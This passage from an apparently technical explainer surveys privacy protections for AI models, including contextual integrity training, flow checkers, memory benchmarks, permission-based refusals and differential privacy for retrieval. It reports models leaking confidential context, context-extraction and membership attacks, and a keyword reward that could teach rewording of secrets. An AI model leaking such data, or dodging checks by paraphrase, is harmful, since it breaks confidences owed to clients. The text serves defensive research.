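All of this requires control over the software that runs the model. A firm that runs an open model on its own servers can change the attention mask, replace the text in a span and compare the results. A firm that sends its documents to another company's model can't, and has to rely on the provider to install the barrier and keep it working after every update. This second firm can still test the barrier by putting an invented fact inside a marked span and asking about it. If the model repeats the fact, the barrier isn't working. A reply of "unknown" doesn't prove that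 the barrier works, because the model might have access to the fact but have learned not to mention it.

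## Training the model to judge which uses are appropriate

Barriers, labels and lists of readers enforce decisions that somebody made earlier. That works for Alder's plan, because the firm knows in advance that the plan is secret and who is working on the bid. For much of what an assistant handles, such decisions are harder to make in advance. Suppose Dana is having an operation on Thursday. A client whose meeting has to move needs to know only that she is away, while her insurer needs the date and the name of the hospital. Labels could cover such cases only if someone foresaw every combination of fact, recipient and reason for writing.

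*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 had to ask a foundation for a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from the applicant's bank records. The email it drafted also mentioned that the applicant had $5,423.15 in its checking account. The user was allowed to see that balance, but the foundation didn't need it. A different foundation might ask for the balance as proof of solvency, in which case the email should include it. A model can tell these cases apart by reading the whole exchange, but not from a label on the bank record.

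Some researchers want the model itself to judge what to share. Models have learned a lot about how people handle information shared in confidence, and better models should make better judgements, while a fixed rule stays as crude as when it was written. Judgement can also help where information is hard to separate, such as in an email thread that mixes a project's schedule with someone's illness.

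### Contextual integrity

Most of this research builds on *contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. The theory holds that an information flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The results are the same in both cases, so whether they should be kept secret depends on more than their content.

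Researchers now usually describe a flow by five parameters. Suppose Dana's assistant sends Lee the price that Alder plans to offer for Birch:

| Parameter | In this flow |
|---|---|
| Sender | Dana, through her assistant |
| Recipient | Lee |
| Subject | Alder |
| Attribute | the price Alder plans to offer |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for work on the bid |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one person to another. Changing any of the five can make the flow wrong. If the recipient is Omar, the email breaks Alder's confidence. The email is just as wrong if the recipient is still Lee but he wants the price so that he can tell Birch how long to hold out. Lee is on the plan's list of readers, but an ordinary list of readers does not record what they may use the information for.

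The theory doesn't specify the norms. They differ between people and change over time, so a model has to learn them from examples, and what it learns depends heavily on who wrote those examples.

### Rewarding the right disclosures

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) taught models these norms with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

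GPT-4 wrote the training cases. Each began with a randomly chosen medium, such as an email or a chat message, and area of life, such as healthcare or finance. Each also had a transmission principle, which required the assistant to keep unrelated information confidential, to share no more than the task needed, or to respect the consent of the person concerned. GPT-4 turned these choices into a task with two lists, one of information the task required and one of information the assistant should withhold. For a private event at a restaurant, the required list might contain the name, the date and the number of guests, and the restricted list might contain personal finances and medical history. GPT-4 then filled in details and mixed the items together under neutral names, to avoid revealing which list each item came from. This produced 729 cases, 590 of them for training.

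The model first had to write out its reasoning, deciding for each item whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. Then it wrote the message. Software searched the message for keywords from the two lists and calculated the reward:

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

$A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

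Suppose a case has three required keywords and two restricted ones. A message with all three required keywords and one restricted one scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A message that reveals all five keywords scores 0, and so does one that reveals none, so the model can't earn a good score by refusing to say anything.

For each case the model writes a group of answers, and the training method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

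$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, within limits that keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Lan and colleagues tested the results on 73 further cases. Each entry shows the share of answers before and after training:

| Model | Everything required | Nothing restricted | Both |
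|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

These are large gains from so few examples, but the biggest model still got only half of the cases completely right.

GPT-4 had written the test cases too, so Lan and colleagues also used PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark of 493 scenarios in which an agent has already read material such as emails and must take a final action, such as sending a reply. Microsoft's post *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that training reduced the share of actions that leaked sensitive information from 50.3 to 33.7 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 47.9 to 31.1 percent for Mistral.

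Mistral's leak rate was even lower, 28.8 percent, when it was instructed to reason about contextual integrity but not trained. But the instruction reduced its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the training raised it to 1.84. Llama's leak rate was about 18 percent with or without the training. The original rate was probably low because Llama's answers were rarely helpful to begin with. Among its helpful answers, the training reduced leakage from 38.9 to 29.4 percent.

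The reward has a serious weakness, because it matches words instead of meaning. Like a filter for copied text, it misses paraphrases, so training could teach a model to reword a secret instead of withholding it. Tamber and colleagues raise this problem and report contradictions in the data. In 28 of the 729 cases, the same value is on both lists. In one hotel booking, the model is rewarded for mentioning "250 attendees" as the number of participants and penalised for the same words as a preparation note.

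### Checking each flow before answering

The second method in Microsoft's post, PrivacyChecker, needs no training. It is a set of instructions that makes the model list the possible information flows, with all five parameters for each, before it acts. The model then marks each flow as allowed or withheld, gives a reason, and writes its message using only the allowed flows. A company can add its own guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private. In Microsoft's example, an agent with access to a résumé and a Social Security number replies to an email, and the checker lets it share only the résumé.

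On PrivacyLens, this reduced leakage from 33.06 to 8.32 percent for GPT-4o and from 36.08 to 7.30 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also turned the benchmark's written scenarios into live tasks in which the agent worked with real tools such as Gmail and Notion. They tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, with two and with three tools:

| Test | General privacy instruction | PrivacyChecker |
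|---|---|---|
| Two tools, written scenario | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, written scenario | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

The general instruction already told the model to be discreet, so the improvement comes from going through the flows one at a time. But with three tools, one live action in six still leaked. The same model lists the flows, judges them and writes the message, so it can overlook a flow or include something it has just decided to withhold. A company can run the checker as a separate step before each action, but a model still makes the decision, and text from an outsider may influence it. PrivacyLens looks for sensitive information in the agent's final action, so these rates also exclude secrets that someone could work out from answers that never state them.

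### Learning from people's judgements

Tamber and colleagues argue that a model can't learn human norms from lists that another model wrote. They paid 599 people to judge 1,350 pairs of messages and collected 3,516 sets of judgements. Each annotator read a scenario and two possible messages, then marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed. The annotators also chose the message they preferred and explained why.

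A frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge. It reads the scenario, the two original messages and the annotators' comments on them, then compares pairs of new messages on a scale from −2 to +2. It compares each pair in both orders, because the order can affect a model's judgment. The model being trained writes four messages per scenario, and the reward for each is its average margin over the other three. A very short message loses up to 4 points, so that the model doesn't avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

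This kind of judge needs the annotators' comments. Without them, its choices were close to chance and the trained model got worse. The researchers also trained a separate judge to predict people's preferences and which messages people thought had leaked. It predicted both fairly well, but models trained with it left out more of what the task needed. The researchers hadn't trained that judge on omissions, because annotators marked too few of them.

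The next table gives results for 200 test scenarios with ordinary instructions. Nemotron is a small open model with 4 billion parameters:

| Model | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Nemotron, original | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
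| Nemotron, reward using people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The keyword reward from Lan and colleagues reduced leaks partly by making the model omit more information. With the annotators' comments, the model leaked half as often as before and omitted slightly less. Instructing GPT-5.5 to protect privacy reduced its leaks, but it still leaked in 14.5 percent of messages.

The scenarios are harder than those in everyday work because Tamber and colleagues kept only those in which a model had already leaked something. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, including their own. Newer models may do better.

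People don't fully agree on the norms either. Two annotators who judged the same message agreed 78 percent of the time on whether it leaked information. Some disagreements come from carelessness, but others are real differences about what is private. A model trained on the average view will therefore sometimes share what a particular user would have kept private. The firm can't rely on the average view to decide whether to share a client's takeover plan.

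### Memories in the wrong conversation

An assistant with long-term memory has to make these judgements in every conversation. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model about 150 facts about a user and has it act for that user in many situations, such as explaining employment gaps to a possible employer. It measures how many private facts the model reveals and how many necessary ones it includes.

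When Tamber and colleagues ran this benchmark in 2026, GPT-5.5 revealed 2.6 percent of the facts it should have withheld, Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed 16.7 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revealed 51.0 percent. GPT-5.5 had an advantage, because the original labels weren't public and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to recreate them. Some of the new labels are hard to defend. Under one of them, a user explaining changes in productivity to a performance review committee needs to mention having had no absences "since becoming sober".

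Even a low rate can add up, because the same memories are available in every task. Suppose the assistant has a 2 percent chance of mentioning Dana's operation in any one message where it shouldn't. If the messages are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 messages is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

Repeating a request further raises the chance of disclosure, because a model that draws its words at random may withhold a fact the first time and reveal it the next. The messages won't be independent in practice, so the actual figure could be quite different. But even one disclosure matters, because the recipient can't be made to forget the fact. A rate for single facts also doesn't cover relations that someone could piece together across sessions.

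A memory can do harm even if nobody learns a secret. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ignore a memory that has nothing to do with the question. For example, an assistant might remember that Lee distrusts technology companies and so give him a more pessimistic valuation of Birch. The benchmark has 200 cases in which a memory from one area of life might affect an answer about another, and 200 in which a stored belief might make the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. Another 100 cases check that the model still uses a memory when it helps. In the first two groups, the model answers each case three times and fails if any answer misuses the memory.

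| Model | Irrelevant memory intruded | Deferred to a stored belief | Didn't fully use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail, so their failure rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. The memories did contribute to the intrusions, because swapping them at random between cases reduced the failure rate to between a half and a twelfth of its original level.

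Pulipaka and colleagues also tried showing the models only memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest setting reduced intrusions from 50 percent to zero, but the models missed a helpful memory in 97 percent of cases that called for one. A memory can be useful without resembling the question, as Dana's diary is for a request about travel.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) keeps all the memories in the context but arranges them under headings such as health, employment and finance. In the most successful version of this method, a second model could add its own headings. This version reduced intrusions by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, and from 69 to 55 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. The models also made slightly better use of helpful memories. Headings hardly changed how often the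 models deferred to the user's beliefs, which stayed at about 95 percent.

The large improvement from headings alone suggests that models can judge relevance better than they do when given an unsorted list. But the model can still use every memory under the headings, and the headings helped least when a memory belonged to more than one area. The benchmark also gives a model at most 16 memories, while a real assistant may collect hundreds.

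### Following written permissions

Some of the firm's rules require no judgment. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can apply such rules when turning a question into a database query. They gave each of 233 databases four roles with different access to its tables and columns. The model received the question, the layout of the database, the user's identity and the permissions. It had to write a query if the user was allowed to see the answer and refuse otherwise. Ordinary software computed the correct decision for every request.

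On the simpler of two sets of databases, GPT-4o-mini refused 71 percent of the forbidden requests, and 91 percent of its refusals were correct. With a few worked examples, Llama 3.1 almost never refused wrongly, but it refused only 57 percent of the forbidden requests. DeepSeek-R1, without examples, refused 92 percent, but about a quarter of its refusals were wrong.

GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for refusals rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when one model wrote the query without seeing the permissions and a second model checked the query against them. In one case, a user who was allowed to see names and departments but not salaries asked for the average salary. A model working alone wrote the query anyway, but the checking model refused because the query used the salary column. A small model trained on permission decisions scored even higher on the simpler databases, at 0.93, but only 0.66 on the more complicated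 set.

Every system performed worse with long permission lists. The two-model system's F1 score was 0.90 with short lists and 0.69 with long ones, which were about 23,000 characters long. Klisura and colleagues also report that it wrongly allowed 33 percent of requests under the long lists. This conflicts with their other figures, in which it refused 97 percent of the forbidden requests, so it isn't clear which kind of error increased.

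Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query. These models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the software that marked the test got every decision right by comparing table and column names. If the firm can state a rule this exactly, it should let software enforce it.

### How further training can undo these norms

A company may also damage a model's judgement unintentionally. For *Privacy Collapse* (January 2026), Goel, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned models on two versions of 3,000 conversations with an office assistant. In one version, the assistant asked before looking in emails and files, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. The assistant completed the tasks equally well in both, and neither version contained a privacy violation, because a personal assistant may reasonably use its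 owner's files.

The researchers then tested the models on PrivacyLens, this time asking them to choose the appropriate action from several options. They measured the change in accuracy relative to the original model, so a fall from 80 to 40 percent correct counts as a 50 percent drop. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percent in models trained on the assistant that asked first. It fell by an average of 70.2 percent in those trained on the assistant that went ahead, and by 98.1 percent in GPT-4o-mini. The average drop on CIMemories was 15 percent.

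Ordinary public datasets had a similar but weaker effect:

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional experiences | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables for debugging | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school maths problems caused almost no damage, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause. Goel and colleagues suggest that the harmful datasets teach a model to treat everything in its context as available for use. The code is the most surprising example because it contains no people, but it rewards the model for displaying whatever values it has.

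Standard tests may not reveal the problem. After training on the emotional conversations or the customer support data, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2 percent, and they kept their general knowledge. To look for an explanation, the researchers compared Llama 3 8B's activations for private and leaky answers and found a direction that separates the two. In the original model's final layers, this direction favoured the private answer. After fine-tuning, it had largely reversed in the last layer, while the corresponding direction for common-sense questions had barely changed.

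Removing the 10 percent of training examples that most pushed the model towards leaky answers reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss on the emotional conversations from 24.3 to 14.9 percent. Replacing half of the office conversations in which the assistant went ahead without asking with ones in which it asked first reduced the loss from 98.1 to 65 percent. Much of the loss remained in both cases. Sorting memories under headings might also help, but Hannoon and colleagues didn't try it on models that had lost their norms in this way.

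The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the newest model they used was GPT-4.1. Putting up to 256 examples of the go-ahead assistant in the model's context, without changing its weights, did no measurable harm. The advisory firm could therefore reduce the risk by putting examples of good service in its assistant's instructions instead of training the assistant on them. If the firm fine-tunes the assistant, it should repeat the privacy tests afterwards, even if the supplier's original model passed them.

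## Limiting how much one document can affect the answer

Tests of a trained model show how often it has revealed too much, but they can't guarantee that its next answer won't. For some questions the firm can get a stronger assurance, because the answer should draw on many documents without depending much on any one of them. Suppose the firm holds 100 takeover files, each from a different client, including Alder's plan. Dana asks whether buyers usually raise their first offer. If the software withholds or masks the other clients' files, the assistant has only one case to go on. If it labels the answer as readable only by people who may read all 100 files, Dana can't see it.

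The firm could instead let the assistant use every file and limit how much each one can change the probability of any answer. The limit covers every possible sentence, so nobody has to judge whether a particular one is a paraphrase, a hint or a coincidence. It also holds if the person asking is hostile, words the question cleverly and already knows a lot about the client. When documents have to be combined, this protects them much better than judging the wording of the answer.

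### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a limit of this kind in 2006, under the name *differential privacy*. Take two collections of documents, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one document, and a system $M$ that chooses its answers partly at random. The system is differentially private if, for every set of answers $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

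and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the largest factor by which one document can raise or lower the probability of an answer, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy. The small allowance $\delta$ covers rare exceptions, and the studies below set it between one in 10,000 and one in a million. With both at zero, the document has no effect at all, which is the exact non-interference that an attention barrier provides.

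Suppose that without Alder's plan, the assistant would name 50 euros as Alder's offer once in 1,000 answers. Leaving $\delta$ aside, adding the plan could raise that probability as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | Highest probability of "50" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, someone who reads the answer learns very little about the plan. At 10, an assistant could name the price almost every time and still satisfy the inequality, though it won't necessarily do so.

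### A vote with noise

The usual way to meet the inequality is a vote. The software divides the documents into groups that don't overlap, and the model answers the question once for each group, using only that group's documents. The software then counts how many groups gave each answer, adds random noise to each count, and publishes the answer with the highest noisy count.

In Dana's case, each of the 100 files can form its own group. The model answers "yes" from 70 of them and "no" from 30. Alder's plan is in only one group, so changing it can change at most one vote, which could narrow the result to 69 to 31.

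"Yes" wins either way, so the noise may seem unnecessary. But if the vote is nearly tied, a single file can decide it, and someone who knows how the others voted can work out Alder's vote from the result. The noise has to be large enough to hide one vote. A common choice is the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a scale that sets how far the noise typically strays. A changed vote lowers one count by one and raises another by one, a total change of two, so a scale of $2/\varepsilon$ is enough. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the scale is 20 votes:

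| Votes before noise | "Yes" published | "No" published |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| 69 to 31 | 85.4% | 14.6% |

Changing the file raises the probability of "no" by a factor of 1.08, which is within the limit of 1.11, but this limit also means Dana gets the wrong answer about one time in seven. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the scale falls to 2 votes and the majority almost never loses. When more documents support an answer, the firm can limit each one's influence more tightly without losing accuracy, so it could get the same accuracy at 0.1 if it had 1,000 files that voted 700 to 300.

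Voting on the next word of a sentence is harder because a model may have 50,000 tokens to choose from. At a noise scale of 20, at least one of 50,000 tokens with no votes would typically gain around 200 from the noise and beat even a unanimous vote. Practical systems therefore consider only the tokens with the most votes, and choosing that shortlist safely weakens the privacy guarantee slightly.

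### Every word adds to the loss

To write a sentence, the software holds a new vote for each token, and every result reveals a little more. Under *basic composition*, the losses simply add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$$

If each token has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a 50-token answer has a total $\varepsilon$ of 5, so the largest factor grows from 1.11 to 148. *Advanced composition* gives a tighter bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, but it requires a larger $\delta$. For these 50 tokens, adding one in 100,000 to $\delta$ lowers the total $\varepsilon$ to about 3.9.

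Further questions add to the loss in the same way. After 20 answers at 5 each, basic composition gives a total of 100, which offers no practical protection. The firm would have to set a budget and stop answering when it runs out. If Dana and Omar might compare their answers, they need to share one budget.

One way to answer more questions within a privacy budget is to track the budget separately for each document. Private-RAG, a system by Liu and colleagues, does this and permanently removes a document from the search once its budget is used up. It answered hundreds of questions at an $\varepsilon$ of about 10, where adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each question would have given about 1,000. The drawback is that the most useful documents are likely to be removed first.

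### From private examples to private documents

Researchers first applied these votes to a model's context in 2023 and 2024, for *in-context learning*, in which the context contains worked examples of a task. A hospital might use past patients' records as examples. A group led by Tong Wu combined the answers a model gave from separate sets of examples. Xinyu Tang's group used the same approach to write artificial examples, which a company can reuse without further loss of privacy.

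*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to documents from a search. Its method, DPVoteRAG, retrieves the most relevant documents and divides them into groups at random. The model proposes the next token from each group, and the software takes a noisy vote among the proposals, adds the winner to the answer and repeats the process. The random division matters when groups hold several documents. If the groups followed the search ranking, a new document at the top could move many others into different groups and change many votes.

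DPVoteRAG often uses up its privacy budget before it answers the question. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, it produced "The Great Gatsby is a" and stopped, because it had used its whole budget on words that the model could have written without any documents.

An improved version, DPSparseVoteRAG, also asks the model for the next token without documents. If a noisy count shows that at least half the groups agree with that token, the software publishes it and holds no vote. The total loss then depends on how many votes the software holds, and not on the length of the answer. The next table shows how often each version's answer contained a correct one, for 100 trivia questions and OPT, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. Koga and colleagues chose the best settings for each budget:

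| Total $\varepsilon$ per question | DPVoteRAG | DPSparseVoteRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

Across the models and datasets, the improved version mostly needed an $\varepsilon$ of at least 10 to beat the same model without any documents. With 50 groups, it runs the model 51 times for every token. Koga and colleagues used only questions with at least 20 relevant documents because they expected a private method to fail with fewer.

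*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, February 2026) describes a method that avoids using privacy budget on every token. The model writes a full answer from each of 80 documents, and the software counts how many answers contain each word. If the most common words appear in clearly more answers than the rest, the software releases them as keywords. The model then answers the question from the keywords alone.

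One document can raise or lower each word's count by one, so it can change the gap between two neighbouring words on the list by at most two. If the gap is larger than that, the same keywords rank highest with or without the document. The software adds noise to this test as well, and if the test fails, the model answers without keywords. The final answer can be any length without further loss of privacy, because it uses nothing private except the keywords.

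The benefit was small. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 21.7 without documents, 22.6 with documents at an $\varepsilon$ of 2, and 25.2 at an $\varepsilon$ of 8. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the documents brought little or no improvement. These figures come from 100 questions that can be answered in a few words, such as who lives in the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. Keywords would be much less useful for comparing two contracts.

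### Limiting scores instead of counting votes

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, work with the model's scores for each possible next token. For every token of the answer, the software runs the model once with each document and once without any. The run without documents already covers grammar and general knowledge, so only the differences from it can reveal anything private. The software cuts each difference off at a maximum of $C$ in either direction and adds the average to the scores without documents:

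$$\bar{\phi} = \phi_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}_C(\phi_i - \phi_{\text{pub}})$$

Here $\phi_{\text{pub}}$ is the set of scores without documents, $\phi_i$ is the set of scores with document $i$, and $B$ is the number of documents. One document can move any score by at most $C/B$. With 100 documents and a $C$ of 1, this limit is 0.01, which changes the probability of a token by about 2 percent at most. The software then draws the next token at random from the probabilities, and this randomness replaces added noise.

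Over an answer of up to $T$ tokens, the total loss is

$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2 B^2 \tau^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the draw is, and $\rho$ is another measure of privacy loss that converts to $\varepsilon$. The formula also shows how little a few documents can contribute. With seven documents, 500 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 10, each document can move a score by roughly 0.07, and all seven together by roughly 0.5. This can raise the odds of one token against another by a factor of about three. That is enough to influence the style and vocabulary of a text, but not to make the model state a price that it would otherwise consider very unlikely.

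Vinod and colleagues had a 1.1-billion-parameter model write artificial hospital discharge summaries, and measured how closely the collection resembled real ones on a scale up to 100. The score was 68.6 without any real summaries. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, it rose to 72.0 with seven real summaries at a time and 75.0 with 31. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, using seven brought no improvement over using none.

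InvisibleInk takes about four to eight times as much computation as ordinary text generation, while earlier methods needed about eight times more than that for text of the same quality. The firm also needs the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and must trust whoever runs the software with all the documents.

*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs less computation because it runs the model only once per token, with all the documents in one context. It adds noise to the scores, with more noise where the model is unsure and very little where it is confident. The researchers reason that attacks succeed most often where the model is unsure. But a model that copies Alder's price straight from the plan may be very confident, and the price would then get hardly any noise.

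The $\varepsilon$ that the method reports describes the noise in one particular answer, not the worst case that the inequality covers. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this is because the software uses the private scores to decide how much noise to add. The tokens that get little noise have no formal guarantee.

The evidence for privacy-aware decoding is therefore its test results. In an attack on a collection of medical conversations, the method cut verbatim leaks from 264 to 127. The paper describes these figures as the number of prompts that produced a leak, but it used only 250 prompts, so the count of 264 must include something else. Adding plain noise on every token did almost as well, with 135 leaks. In another test, with Llama 2, the strictest settings stopped all leaks but made the output unusable.

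### What the limit leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much one document can affect the answer, but the same fact may appear in many documents. If ten files mention Alder's price, they can change ten votes and together raise the probability of an answer by a factor of up to $e^{10\varepsilon}$. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each document therefore becomes 10 for the price. If most of the groups contain the price, the winning answer will include it, even though the guarantee still holds for each document.

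The firm can deal with this by counting everything from one client as a single record and putting it in the same group. Koga and colleagues say their method can be adapted this way, though the answers may be less accurate. Most of the methods avoid the problem by assuming it doesn't arise. Koga and colleagues assume one record per person, and *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024), which also combines answers token by token, assumes that each document concerns only one individual. Vinod and colleagues protect single texts, so a patient with five discharge summaries gets weaker protection than a patient with one. At the firm, someone would have to find every email that repeats the price, including those filed under another client.

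The limit also hides facts that appear in only one document, even from people who need them. If Lee asks what Alder plans to offer, only one of the 100 files, the plan, produces a vote for "50". The vote hides the price from Lee as it would from Omar, because differential privacy works the same way no matter who asks. For this question, the firm needs a list of who may read the plan, and the model should read the plan directly.

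With only one document in the context, no other documents can mask its influence. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, an answer with one vote loses to a rival with none 38 percent of the time. With three documents that all support the same answer, the rival wins 20 percent of the time. The firm therefore can't use a vote to protect the plan when someone asks what Birch is worth and the only sources are the plan, the accounts and the share prices, but it can use one for questions about its whole archive.

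### Redaction and rewriting

Most companies would find it easier to change the documents. Software can replace names and numbers with blanks or invented ones, or a model can summarise each passage before another model uses it. These methods work with a single document and need no vote, but they don't limit what the remaining text reveals. If the software removes "50 euros" from the plan but leaves "a quarter above the current price", anyone who knows that Birch trades at 40 can work out the offer. A summary may keep the same information in new words, which a ban on copying also allows.

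They can also make answers much worse. One method discards every passage whose vector is too far from the question's, so a request such as "please repeat all the context" brings back little. According to Liu and colleagues' October 2026 survey, this reduced copying in one study, but the answers' ROUGE-L score fell from 0.39 to 0.13. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order. The filter also wouldn't protect Alder from an ordinary question about Birch, because the plan closely matches the question.

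In another study that the survey covers, anonymising documents reduced by up to 35 percent the share of relevant passages that a search found. Some private information still leaked, at rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about company emails. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers, that a search may need the personal details to find the right passage, so the software might have to remove them afterwards, which leaves them exposed in the database.

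Wang and colleagues tested two of these methods against their attack on the medical conversations. Summarising the passages cut the leaks from 264 to 150, and filtering by distance cut them to 140. Both results are fairly close to the 127 leaks under privacy-aware decoding, so adding noise seems less valuable when it comes without a real guarantee.

An October 2026 paper doubts whether the guarantee is worth its cost even when it is real. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that it may be more than companies need against known attacks. They multiply the vectors of all documents and questions by the same secret random matrix, which shortens them but roughly preserves which ones are similar. The search then sometimes returns a close alternative instead of the best match. On court judgments, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the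 results were:

| Method | F1 score of answers | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97.3 | 21.3% |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, $\varepsilon$ of 10 | 93.5 | 2.9% |
| Random projection | 95.4 | 2.1% |

These are good results for such a simple method, but it still puts the whole selected passage into the context. If the search selects Alder's plan for Omar's question, the method doesn't limit what the answer can take from the plan. The low leakage rate therefore may not hold for attacks other than those Yao and colleagues tried.

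Yao and colleagues' tests also show that a large $\varepsilon$ may give little protection. On a collection of web pages, the unprotected system leaked 358 items. DPSparseVoteRAG leaked none at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, but 79 at 10 and 203 at 20. Koga and colleagues had found that at an $\varepsilon$ of 10, an attacker trying to guess whether a particular medical conversation was in a collection did no better than chance. The two attacks had different aims, and Yao and colleagues made ten attempts at each item. Koga and colleagues' guarantee covers one question at a time, so under basic composition ten attempts at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 can add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 100.

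## Can a model hold information without revealing it?

Differential privacy needs many documents, but some questions depend on only one. If Omar asks whether he may buy Birch shares, the assistant can answer correctly only if it knows about Alder's plan. The firm may then put the plan in the context and tell the assistant to keep it secret. People disagree about whether this works, partly because they mean different things by "keeping a secret".

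Researchers who train models to be discreet usually count a secret as kept if the answer doesn't state it, verbatim or in paraphrase. Benchmarks such as CIMemories score models this way. Supporters of isolation object that the secret may still affect which numbers, topics or phrases the model chooses, and that someone could infer the secret from those choices.

Supporters of training can reply that the firm already trusts Lee on the same terms. He has read both confidential files, and nobody expects what he says to be entirely unaffected by them. But anyone with an account can question a thousand copies of a commercial model, each given a different invented secret, to learn how a secret changes its answers, which nobody can do with Lee.

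### Stating and revealing

An answer states a secret if a reader can find it in the text. It reveals something about the secret if a reader can guess the secret better than before. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new estimate:

$$P(s \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{answer})}$$

Suppose Omar thinks Alder's offer is equally likely to be 50 or 70 euros. He asks what Birch is worth, and the assistant says "about 55". If the assistant gives that answer 6 percent of the time when the plan contains 50 and 3 percent of the time when it contains 70, the probability of 50 rises from a half to two thirds. After five independent answers, each twice as likely with 50 as with 70, the probability is 32/33, or about 97 percent, even though none of the answers states the price.

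The assistant satisfies non-interference if the price in the plan doesn't change the probability of any answer. Omar then learns nothing about the price, however many answers he gets. An assistant that doesn't meet this condition may still be safe in practice, because Omar can use the difference in probabilities only if he knows how the model behaves with each price in its context.

### The guessing game

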